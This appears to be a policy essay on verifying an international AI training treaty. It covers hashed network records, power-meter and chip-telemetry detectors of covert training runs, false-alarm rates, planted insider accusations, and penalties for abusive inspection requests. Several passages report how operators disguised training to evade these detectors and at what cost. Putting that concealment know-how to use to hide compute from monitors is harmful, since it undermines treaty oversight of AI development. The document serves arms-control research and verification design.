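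It is hard to find computers that two rivals would both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics, and Cankaya reports that they failed at anything beyond very simple circuits. The 2026 designs avoid the problem by letting each side rely on its own equipment and watch the other's. When the verifier's device sends out a hash, a piece of fused glass fibre splits the light so that the owner gets an identical copy and can check that the device sent nothing else. Both sides then need to inspect only simple optical parts, which contain no software.

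In theory, confidential data would never leave the owner's building, even in encrypted form, and the audit would normally report only whether the chosen records passed. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might one day replace the audit room, but Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they mature. The audit room is the most delicate part of the design because it would hold computers that a rival had programmed, working on the owner's secrets. Cankaya thinks that a leak of even a few bits from it could matter, so it would need stricter isolation than the data centre around it.

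The records would also show where a country keeps its chips. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist this if they consider the chips important to their strength, and propose equipment that would report what chips were doing while making their location hard to determine.

Shavit says that refusing to cooperate would itself indicate guilt, as it does in a financial audit. That inference is fair only if honest states seldom refuse. If these privacy protections worked, honest states would have less reason to refuse. The protections would therefore help a state that opened its records, but one that still refused would look more suspicious than before.

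### What exists in December 2026

*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey David (in Somerville) published on 1 December 2026, concludes that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today". David is a blogger who disclaims expertise, but the engineers' own papers support this conclusion. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Since then, researchers have produced more detailed designs, but not a working system.

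| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Equipment that copies and stores network traffic | On sale; Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 such devices in Frankfurt |
| Device that removes hidden signals from traffic | University prototype; nobody has built the tamper-resistant version a treaty would probably need |
| Hashing of traffic that two rivals can both check | Design and a small simulation |
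| Exact reruns of a model answering questions | Working under fixed conditions |
| Reliable test that a training record is genuine | Open research problem when Shavit wrote in 2023 |
| Audit room with computers from several parties | Design |

Cankaya and colleagues say that their device still needs practical testing. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, but they argue that existing commercial software is fast enough. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya, estimates that recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of the site. Price is a smaller obstacle than the unanswered practical questions,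 such as what the traffic consists of and whether splitting the light works reliably at data-centre speeds. Specialists would also have to attack a finished system to see whether it held up.

Other methods are also at an early stage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has tried one of them, power metering, on a chip. But the field is growing. In May, FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to work on trustworthy evidence about AI systems that does not require unrestricted access to them. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, explored how far the US and China could cooperate on verification.

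The type of treaty will affect how soon an accused state could use the tools. Under a complete ban on training, the state could clear a site by showing that its chips ran only approved models. Under a cap, it would have to show that each training run stayed within the limit, which *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls arguably more demanding technically. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues permits small runs and some larger approved ones, so it would need the second check.

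If states agreed to a pause now, David (in Somerville) expects they would have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. An accused state could then show that its machines were idle, but it could not produce an audited record of their work. Harack and colleagues estimate that full-scale verification would take at least a year to prepare, and perhaps several. Records protect a state only from the day they start, so an early treaty would leave an initial period for which no later audit could clear it.

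Companies could shorten that period by starting before any treaty exists. Shavit suggests they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs, but notes that this would not show they had trained nothing else.

### Which accusations the records can answer

The designers accept that records from known sites do not settle an accusation about an unknown one. Shavit promises only to show that no forbidden training took place on chips the verifier can monitor, and Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared sites outside the scope of their work. Whether records help an innocent state therefore depends on whether the accusation concerns a known site.

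| Accusation | What good records could show |
|---|---|
| A named cluster at a declared site trained a forbidden model in March | What the cluster did in March, with random reruns to test the account |
| A declared training run was larger than the state reported | The run's total FLOP, from its transcript |
| The state moved chips from a declared site to a warehouse for a week | Whether those chips were at work on the declared site that week |
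| A warehouse held chips that the state never declared | Nothing directly |
| The country has a secret cluster somewhere | Nothing directly |
| A declared site trained a forbidden model before recording began | Nothing reliable |

Whether the state could refute the cooling contractor's story of 2,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse depends on where the chips supposedly came from. If the contractor said they came from a declared data centre, the state could produce their serial numbers and show that they were processing customers' queries 300 kilometres away that week. If the contractor said that nobody had ever declared them, even perfect logs from every known site would not refute the story.

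A rival that understood the system would choose the second version. It would still have to explain how the accused state obtained 2,000 chips that appeared in no directory, and the verifier could ask the factories and sellers about them. How hard that question is to answer depends on how many chips are already uncounted.

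## The case that institutions and politics decide whether a false report works

The third position gives less weight to physical traces than to who hears a report, how they test it, and what happens to an accuser who lies. Governments may reject a false accusation against a state that cannot account for every chip if they do not demand a perfect account, and they may believe one against a state with excellent records if they have already decided that it cheats. Nobody has tested this position under an AI treaty. Its support comes from the history of nuclear test ban talks, economic models of corporate whistleblowers, and the rules of two existing treaties.

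### Who decides how much proof is enough

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring means gathering evidence about what a state is doing, while *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) describes verification as "a judgment, made at the political level". For example, a seismologist can tell a government how small an underground nuclear test would have to be to escape notice, but the government decides whether a test that small matters.

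In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher follows the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's and concludes that Washington's assumptions about verification made stable agreements harder to reach. Applying this lesson to AI, Daley argues that better instruments narrow the range of reasonable opinions about what counts as "adequate" verification, and politicians then choose within that range.

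Seismic instruments could do little to settle the 1963 dispute over whether to hold three or seven inspections a year. As an invented example, if they had left 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have given a 6% chance of reaching the site of one secret test, and seven visits a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but someone would still have had to decide whether the lower chance was enough to deter Moscow and whether the higher one justified the extra access. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that such answers depend on political beliefs, including those about the usefulness of nuclear weapons and the nature of international relations.

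Those beliefs can change while the evidence and a country's behavior stay the same. Gallagher describes a group of American strategists in the 1960s who considered verification adequate if it could deter militarily significant violations, or detect them in time to prevent harm. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with a stricter test, "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection more. It then judged that two agreements from the 1970s failed the new test.

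Officials can also exaggerate the doubt. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares its title with Gallagher's book, argues that American opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in their country's monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw in seismic methods. It concludes that adequate verification was feasible and that the main obstacle to tighter limits was several administrations' unwillingness to face the underlying policy question.

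This history supports the claim that politics sets the standard of proof, but it doesn't show that evidence is irrelevant. Even a hostile government would have trouble defending a story that audited records contradicted. Political judgement has the most influence when evidence is lacking, as with an alleged site full of undeclared chips.

How governments handle complaints also matters. The same strategists wanted governments to treat a suspected violation as a continuation of the negotiations, with the two sides discussing what the rules meant, why a breach might have happened and how to fix it. An innocent state could then explain itself before anyone announced a verdict. The 1996 test ban treaty has such a procedure, but the Open Nuclear Network (2024) finds that the procedure has received far less attention than the treaty's monitoring stations and inspections.

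### What the audience already believes

A government may act on a report it thinks is probably false. If it weighs harms by their probability, it will act once the chance that the report is true, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a real violation, exceeds the harm of acting. If acting does 50 units of harm, a government that puts the harm of ignoring a violation at 1,000 would act at any probability above 5%, while one that puts it at 200 would wait until the probability passed 25%. In the earlier example, a single insider report raised the probability of a violation to 24%, so the first government would act and the second would keep investigating.

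In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), written with James McKeon, the nuclear policy analyst Panda warns people working on AI verification against planning for the worst case. Panda observes that governments find it harder to set the worst scenarios aside when a technology's possible consequences are greater. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never really left American planning. Panda also thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, though technology limited it too, and expects the same for AI.

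The warning is sensible, but it does not establish how likely or how harmful a violation is. Someone who believes that a covert training run could lead to human extinction, as the staff behind the draft treaty do, has a reason to act even if a violation is unlikely. An innocent state's best protection may be the harm that acting on a false report could do, since attacking its data centres could start a war. If a government rates the harm from acting at 500 instead of 50, and the harm from an unchecked violation still at 1,000, it should wait until it thinks the report is at least 50% likely to be true.

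What an audience already believes also matters, and some audiences already expect cheating. In July, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* by Dodge and Hochberg (2026). They argue that China favours international limits on AI partly because "Beijing intends to cheat" while American companies obey the law. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. They also argue that effective verification is impossible because AI models are proprietary.

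Dodge and Hochberg argue against signing a treaty and do not discuss planted reports. But a reader who accepted their view would probably believe an accusation against China and would be unlikely to change their mind after a clean inspection. The next table uses the earlier invented figures, in which an insider report is six times as likely when a state is cheating as when it is complying, and a thorough search finds 90% of real violations.

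| Belief that the state is cheating before the report | After the report | After a thorough search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 86% | 38% |
| 80% | 96% | 71% |

All three audiences respond to the evidence in the same way but still end up far apart. The most suspicious one remains 71% confident after a search that would have caught nine cheats out of ten. Someone who thought verification impossible would give the search no weight and stay at 96%. Gallagher makes the related argument that evidence alone cannot settle disputes about things such as a foreign leader's intentions.

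Politics can also protect an accused state, even a guilty one. A government that has invested in an agreement may not want to hear that its partner is cheating. The New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes how negotiators can have incentives "to try to know less" about violations they have already detected. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China must both agree to a challenge inspection. A report about a third country, whether planted or true, would therefore fail if either government preferred not to pursue it.

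### How a verifier's response changes who reports

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models how an authority can use reports that nobody can check directly. A witness can report someone who may misbehave, and the authority decides whether to intervene. The potential wrongdoer can credibly threaten to punish the witness if the authority does so. The more closely the authority follows the witness's reports, the more an intervention reveals about whether the witness talked, and the better the wrongdoer can target the threat. An authority that is too responsive therefore stops receiving reports. To keep receiving them, it has to weaken the link between reports and interventions, even though it then misses some cases it could have acted on.

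An example with invented numbers shows how this would work for a treaty. Suppose that an insider reports a state in one year out of ten. If the verifier inspects after every report and only then, an inspection proves that someone reported the state, which can start looking for the insider. Suppose instead that the verifier inspects after 70% of reports and also in 20% of the years without one. The chance that an inspection followed a report is then only 28%.

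The mixed policy would also make planting a report less useful. A rival that sent a witness would raise the chance of an inspection from 20% to 70%, instead of from zero to 100% under the automatic policy. Each inspection would do less damage to the inspected state's reputation, because some inspections would happen without an accusation.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel mainly study frightened witnesses, so applying their result to coached ones takes an extra step. An insider whom a rival has invented, or has already moved abroad, has little to fear from the accused state. If the verifier's automatic response silences people, it will therefore mostly silence genuine insiders. In the earlier example, 150 of 625 reports were true. If fear kept half of those 150 witnesses quiet, the share of true reports would fall from 24% to 14% (75 of 550).

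### Rewards, penalties and false reports

Treaty drafters may want to pay insiders who report violations, or to punish those who lie. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) study how large the rewards and penalties should be relative to each other. In their basic model, a firm decides whether to break the law, and an employee who knows what it did can report it truthfully, accuse it falsely or stay silent. An employee who accuses the firm receives a reward if the court convicts it and pays a penalty if the court acquits it. The court sometimes convicts innocent firms and sometimes acquits guilty ones, but it makes each error less than half the time.

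A report, true or false, is worth making when the odds of winning the case are higher than the penalty divided by the reward. If the court convicts an innocent firm 10% of the time, the odds of winning with a false report are one to nine, so the penalty must be at least a ninth of the reward to discourage false reports. Because the court is right more often than not, a penalty equal to the reward discourages false reports while leaving true ones worthwhile.

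The model also shows how false reports weaken the incentive to obey the law. Suppose a convicted firm is fined 100, and the court wrongly acquits 20% of guilty firms and wrongly convicts 10% of innocent ones. If employees report only guilty firms, breaking the law costs a firm 80 on average, and obeying it costs nothing. If employees report every firm, obeying the law costs 10 on average, so a firm saves only 70 by obeying. Similarly, a state that expected to be falsely accused and punished even if it complied with an AI treaty would have less reason to comply.

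Fear of retaliation makes it harder to encourage truthful reports while deterring false ones. With a reward of 100 and a penalty of 50, a truthful employee can expect to gain from reporting if the chance of winning is above about 33%. If the employer would also retaliate with damage worth 30, win or lose, the chance must be above about 53%. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that the reward must then be much larger than the penalty, and that these schemes do not work where courts are inaccurate or penalties for lying are mild.

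American experience is fairly encouraging within those limits. Some programmes pay whistleblowers up to 30% of the money the government recovers, and Buccirossi and colleagues report that false claims have not been a major problem. They also cite a study of large American companies in which employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where such rewards were available, compared with 14% elsewhere. However, these programmes are backed by perjury laws and courts, and a judge can identify the people who make the reports.

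A treaty would usually have none of these. The Carnegie Endowment points out that evidence from verification seldom reaches a court, and governments instead argue over it in the media, in treaty bodies or at the UN Security Council. The verifier might also miss more than half of real violations. If it found only 30% of them and wrongly confirmed 5% of false reports, a penalty below about 5% of the reward would not deter liars, and one above about 43% would deter people telling the truth. A penalty equal to the reward works in the basic model but would end truthful reporting in this case.

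The larger difference is that a planted witness works for a sponsor. A rival state could pay the witness whether or not the verifier believed the story, compensate them for any punishment and give them somewhere safe to live. Official rewards and penalties would have little effect on this witness, whatever the ratio between them, so the penalty would have to fall on the state behind them.

### What a planted report is worth to its sponsor

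The sponsor's expected payoff can be written as a simple formula:

p × B − e × C − c

Here p is the chance that the audience members believe the report, B is what the sponsor gains if they believe it, e is the chance that someone exposes the sponsor, C is the penalty for exposure, and c is the cost of producing the report. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these quantities for an AI treaty.

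Suppose p is 0.3, B and C are both 100, and c is 1. If the chance of exposure is 0.1, the payoff is 30 − 10 − 1 = 19, and a state that cared only about this payoff would plant the report. If the chance is 0.4, the payoff is 30 − 40 − 1 = −11, and it would not. The state breaks even when the chance of exposure is 0.29.

A treaty could also deter the sponsor at the lower chance of exposure, but the penalty would have to rise from 100 to more than 290. With the original penalty, the payoff would be negative if the audience became harder to persuade and p fell from 0.3 to just under 0.11. Doubling the production cost would reduce the payoff by only 1. If a report really costs this little to produce, the production cost does little to explain whether states would use the tactic.

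The formula treats belief and exposure as unrelated, although a story that collapses early is both exposed and disbelieved. It covers only one accusation, but a state caught lying would find it harder to persuade anyone next time, and C should include that loss of credibility. It also ignores timing. A sponsor that launches a cyberattack on its rival's data centres in the week of the accusation keeps much of its gain even if an inquiry exposes the lie a year later.

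### Treaty penalties for abusive accusations

Negotiators have tried to raise C in two treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governs challenge inspections in its article on consultations, cooperation and fact-finding. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) also has inspection rules, but no state has been able to use them because the treaty has not entered into force.

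| Rule | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for a request | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations or a state's own technical means |
| Decision | Inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours | At least 30 Council members must vote for it within 96 hours |
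| Accuser's duty | Refrain from unfounded requests | Refrain from unfounded or abusive requests |
| Penalty for abuse | Council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs | Council can charge the accuser for preparations, and suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the Council |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules favour the accuser. To block an inspection, 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members would have to agree within 12 hours that the request was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. After an inspection, the Council must review whether the accuser abused its right to request one. The only specific penalty is that the accuser may have to pay for the inspection, which would be a trivial expense for a state that had damaged a major rival.

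The test ban rules give more protection to the accused. Thirty of the Council's 51 members must support an inspection, and the accused state has 72 hours to respond before they decide. The request must rest on technical information, so an insider's word is not enough by itself. A similar rule in an AI treaty would prevent a rival from obtaining an inspection with only a coached witness. It would also block an inspection based on a genuine insider's account if the government had hidden the project from every sensor, and insiders might be the verifier's best source in the treaty's first years. A compromise would let an insider's account justify a request for clarification but require some physical evidence before an inspection, and more before any use of force.

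No state appears ever to have requested a chemical challenge inspection. The OPCW, which runs the convention, covers how it keeps inspectors prepared for one in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The lack of requests does not show that the penalty for abuse deters accusers, because governments have had other reasons not to ask, including fear of demands in return and reluctance to confront a powerful state. It also means that nobody knows how the Council would decide whether an accuser had acted abusively.

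### Whether the rules reach a hidden sponsor

The duties in both treaties fall on states, so their effect depends largely on how the false report arrives. If the sponsor itself requests an inspection and cites its planted insider, the duty to avoid unfounded requests applies. But the sponsor can reply that its source deceived it, and the Council would need evidence from inside the sponsor's intelligence service to disprove this.

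The sponsor could instead send the insider to a newspaper or to another government that knows nothing of the plot. If that government then requested an inspection, it would honestly believe the claim, and the sponsor would have requested nothing. The test ban treaty also lets its Council deal with abuse of any right the treaty creates, but a state does not need a treaty right to brief a journalist. Neither article sets a penalty for the insider.

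The draft AI treaty's anonymous channel would give false reports a third route, because the Council could order an inspection without any state openly making the accusation. The secrecy that protects an honest engineer from prison would also hide whoever sponsored a false report.

This is a strong objection to the hope that penalties will deter planted reports. A sponsor that hides behind its source can make both e and C small. But a hidden sponsor can't openly back the story without drawing attention to itself, and an anonymous story with no government behind it should persuade fewer people. The table extends the earlier illustration, with the production cost still at 1.

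| Situation | p | B | e | C | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor takes part openly | 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | +19 |
| Sponsor hides, and the audience believes the report as readily | 0.3 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | +27 |
| Sponsor hides, and the audience discounts unsupported reports | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | +7 |
| As above, and states must wait for an inspection before acting | 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 | 100 | −1 |

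In the second row, the penalty would have to reach 1,450 to deter the sponsor. No treaty is likely to impose that on a major power, so institutions can probably do more by making reports harder to exploit than by punishing the states that plant them. The verifier could require independent support before acting, and the treaty could forbid states to use force until an inspection was over. The draft treaty's emergency exception weakens that ban.

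How often a sponsor would be exposed depends on how well witnesses and forged documents stand up to scrutiny. If exposure is much more common than one case in fifty, penalties regain some of their deterrent effect.

### Inspections that need no accuser

Another way to reduce the influence of accusers is to let instruments trigger inspections. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose an AI treaty organisation that would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They are concerned about guilty states that nobody dares to accuse, and observe that governments do not invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a great-power patron.

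The proposal could help innocent states too. Inspections triggered by a published rule would carry less stigma than those triggered by an accusation, and an insider's story would look weaker if the instruments had detected nothing unusual. Inspectors employed by an international body might also be more believable when they cleared someone. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other under 95% of bilateral arrangements, while institutions supplied the inspectors in almost half of multilateral ones. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

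The triggers would also create false alarms. If a country had 500 monitored sites, and each produced a false alarm on one day in 10,000, the country would face about 18 a year, close to the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to later work. A stricter trigger would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real violations, so governments would again have to decide how much doubt to accept. A rival that learned of an alarm could also time its planted report to match, so that the insider's account would seem to explain the alarm.

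## What traces a training run leaves at a monitored site

Instruments could trigger inspections without an accuser, but only if they can detect training. The first premise of the case for the accuser, that training leaves little lasting residue, is largely true in the weeks after a run but largely false during it. Thousands of chips training a model draw power in a distinctive rhythm, exchange data constantly, and give off heat, sound and electromagnetic signals that sensors beside the racks could pick up.

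| Trace | While the run is under way | After it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Demand rises and falls with each step of training | A billing total, unless a meter stored detailed readings |
| Heat, sound and electromagnetic signals | Nearby sensors can register them | Nothing, unless the sensors stored readings |
| Network traffic | Chips exchange data throughout | Logs, if the operator kept them |
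| Chip activity | Counters on each chip report temperature, power draw and memory use | Past readings, if software saved them |
| The model | Its parameters sit in the chips' memory | The saved file, unless someone deletes it |
| People | Engineers and contractors are at work | Memories, messages and documents |

### What is left after the run

Most of what remains helps an accuser more than an innocent state. An electricity bill looks more promising for the accused, because the power company issues it without knowing that anyone will make an accusation. But a bill records only total energy, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this total reveals little about the amount of computing. The energy a chip spends on one operation depends on the numbers it multiplies, their format and where they sit in memory, so the same bill is consistent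 with very different amounts of work. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, they calculated that even a perfect meter could miss hidden work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity, and 116% in the worst case. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind the operator declared.)

The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, when the verifier could also rerun the declared work. At the earlier example site with 20,000 H100s, 5.9% of a month's work would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft treaty's ceiling. A very low bill can therefore show that a site stood idle, but a normal bill shows almost nothing about what a busy site was doing.

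Nuclear and chemical inspectors have more evidence to examine after the event. Iran tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a Tehran workshop in 1999 and 2002, and later altered the building. When inspectors swabbed it in August 2003, they still found particles of highly enriched uranium, as the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that November. In 1994, chemists at Britain's Porton Down laboratory reported that soil collected from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an alleged attack still contained breakdown products of the nerve agent sarin.

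A state accused of covert training cannot clear itself by letting inspectors swab its chips, but it also avoids the risk that contamination will be mistaken for evidence against it. In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that most of the highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran had probably come from imported equipment rather than from enrichment in Iran.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips could create a lasting record of computing by issuing signed certificates of how large a job was or how many hours the chip had been active.

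### Why synchronized training shows up in power use

A large model takes far too long to train on one chip, so developers divide each step of training among thousands. Each chip processes its share of the data and works out how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results before any starts the next step. They run near full power while computing and draw less while exchanging results. Because they all do this together, the whole site's power demand rises and falls.

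Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model the power demand of a training run as a cycle of computing and data exchange that repeats about once a second. In their model, computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and demand falls by around 30% during the exchange. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swings at tens of megawatts per data centre.

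Inference has no such regular rhythm. A server answering customers' questions continually adds and drops requests, so its demand varies at many speeds at once. A single chip training alone barely shows the rhythm either, because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, each training step changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

Grid engineers noticed the power swings before arms control researchers did, because the swings can disturb the wider power system. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. Sites that meet such limits may show a weaker rhythm whether or not they are hiding a training run. The lack of a strong rhythm in a site's power record would then be weaker evidence that no training took place.

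### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could reveal training. They had no recordings from a real facility with many chips, so they simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model and inference with their own. In each simulated five-minute recording, one dominant job took 90% of the peak AI power and several small training jobs ran in the background. The dominant job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200.

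Looking for a spike at one frequency, the obvious method, works badly because the rhythm drifts. One overheated or faulty chip can slow every step for seconds or hours. In the simulations, this method detected 98% of the training recordings when the rhythm was steady but only 59% when it drifted slightly.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Their software cuts the power recording into 16-second slices and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for strong variation at a frequency that shifts only gradually from one slice to the next. Training produces this pattern, whereas inference produces scattered variation. The software scores the best match it finds and flags the recording if the score passes a threshold, set so that 1% of recordings without a dominant training run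 would pass by chance.

At that false-alarm rate, the software flagged at least 96% of the training recordings, even with the largest drift tested. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A laboratory instrument can easily meet this requirement, but an ordinary billing meter, which typically adds up energy over many minutes, would not.

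They then simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried to hide from it. In 43 of 46 settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of the recordings. The strongest concealment method they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. In a small training experiment, that method needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

Real runs last much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's readings into one test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Against the strongest concealment, it caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 200, the evidence did not build up, so this test would not have caught them however long it ran. In 2,000 simulated days without a dominant training run, it raised three false alarms.

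These results are encouraging but come from simulated sites, and Kimpson and colleagues are clear about what could change them. The false-alarm rate is reliable only if real data centres resemble their model, and they have not checked the inference half of that model against measurements. They estimated the overhead of concealment using a model with 30 million parameters, far fewer than a modern one has. Their main experiments also assume that the forbidden run uses most of the metered power, whereas a 2,000-chip run at a site with 20,000 chips would use about a tenth.

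The other difficulty would remain even with perfect data, because the meter detects a repeating schedule and many loads besides training repeat. Three more elaborate detectors were tested on five loads that were not training, including a power controller's cycle, a scientific program with a regular loop, and customer requests arriving at fixed intervals. Each detector scored all five as training at least 97% of the time. Better software cannot distinguish two loads that draw power in the same way, because their readings are the same.

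*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes similar power swings at a substation that supplies a data centre in the area of Dominion Energy, an American utility. The swings came to light after an outage on a nearby line, so engineers at first mistook them for grid instability. Much longer records showed that the data centre's own load was cycling. Cheerla puts the frequency at about 0.4 cycles a second, which is within the band that the training detector searches, but no one can tell from the frequency alone what the chips were computing.

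A meter would also be less useful under the draft treaty's cap than under a complete ban on training, because it could detect the rhythm of both permitted and forbidden runs but could not reliably measure their size.

### Reading the activity of individual chips

Measurements closer to the chip can separate some workloads that look alike from outside the building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, which does not happen during inference.

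The researchers also recorded 680 samples of training disguised in four ways. When a disguise was new to it, the software detected at least 99% of the samples for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

The probe has to sit beside the chip, so a verifier would need access to the machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) avoids this by relying on nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report about themselves once a second. Using data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, its software identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Accuracy fell to 43–87% against the hardest disguises, which Rahman and Tajdari designed after studying an earlier version of the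 software. These figures assume that nobody can forge the chips' reports. To be sure of that, a verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues point out does not yet exist.

In November 2026, Kimpson tested software that learned only what approved work looked like on one H200 and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among approved work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. If that rate held, a site that monitored 100 chips would have to explain about 270 false alarms a day.

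This approach suits a site that does a few things repeatedly. It would burden a cloud company whose customers bring new programs every day, because the software flags any work the company has not declared. Approved work can also look different from day to day. In a smaller test, software given recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### What a clean record is worth to the accused state

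Like hashed records, a power meter can help an accused state only if it was running at the time of the alleged training. In the earlier example, 150 of the 625 accused parties were guilty, so without a meter each party's probability of guilt stays at 24%. With a working meter and the daily test, about 20 of the guilty parties would escape detection if all 150 used the strongest known concealment. Almost all 475 innocent parties would pass, so the probability of guilt for a party that passed would fall to about 4%, or close to zero if the guilty parties had not tried to hide. These figures apply only to declared sites.

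The accused state would also have to show that the monitor was working. In one of Kimpson's tests, a mistake in setting up the software made it miss all 188 hidden episodes while raising no alarm on approved work. Its output would have suggested that the site was doing only approved work, hence the warning that "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one". The remedy is to run a known training job from time to time and check that the software flags it. An innocent state has a strong interest in insisting on these tests and having the verifier keep the results, because nobody can run them after the fact.

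Utilities may already hold useful records that they collected for other reasons. Instruments on the grid commonly take 30 or 60 readings a second, more than fast enough to show a rhythm of one cycle a second, and Dominion's record covered about a year. NASPI, a North American group that works on grid measurement, has studied how well such instruments can track swings in the power use of large data centres. A state accused of a run before any treaty monitoring began could ask its utilities for these records. They would be weaker evidence than readings from a verifier's own meter, because the utility is in the accused state and may answer to its government. But a utility that had sent copies abroad before the accusation, perhaps to a research group, would be much harder to accuse of tampering.

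### False alarms across 1,000 innocent sites

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can produce many false alarms when a verifier monitors many sites. The table assumes 1,000 monitored sites, none of which is cheating, and uses the rates from the experiments.

| Check | False-alarm rate | Innocent sites flagged in one round | Innocent sites flagged at least once in a year of daily rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
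| One reading of the chips' own counters | 3.06% | about 31 | all 1,000 |
| One five-minute power recording | 1% | 10 | about 974 |
| One full day of power readings | 0.1% | 1 | about 306 |

The last column assumes that a false alarm on one day doesn't make one more likely the next day. Even with the best test, the verifier would have to handle about one flag a day, and almost a third of the innocent sites would have been flagged at least once by the end of the year. In theory, the daily test can run for months without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. But a long quiet period would make it slow to detect a training run that began later, so a verifier would probably restart the test often.

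Innocent loads that resemble training are a more serious problem than chance. If 20 of the 1,000 sites regularly ran one of these loads, the detector would flag nearly all 20 in every round, so repeating the test would not remove the false flags. If one other site were hosting a real forbidden run, a single round would produce about 22 flags, only one of them correct. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier keep a list of the known innocent rhythms at each facility, as astronomers do for the noise of their own instruments. An innocent state would benefit from helping to write that list before anyone accuses it.

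### How a false alarm could support a planted report

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish guilt. That distinction would be hard to maintain if an insider came forward with a story that seemed to explain the alarm.

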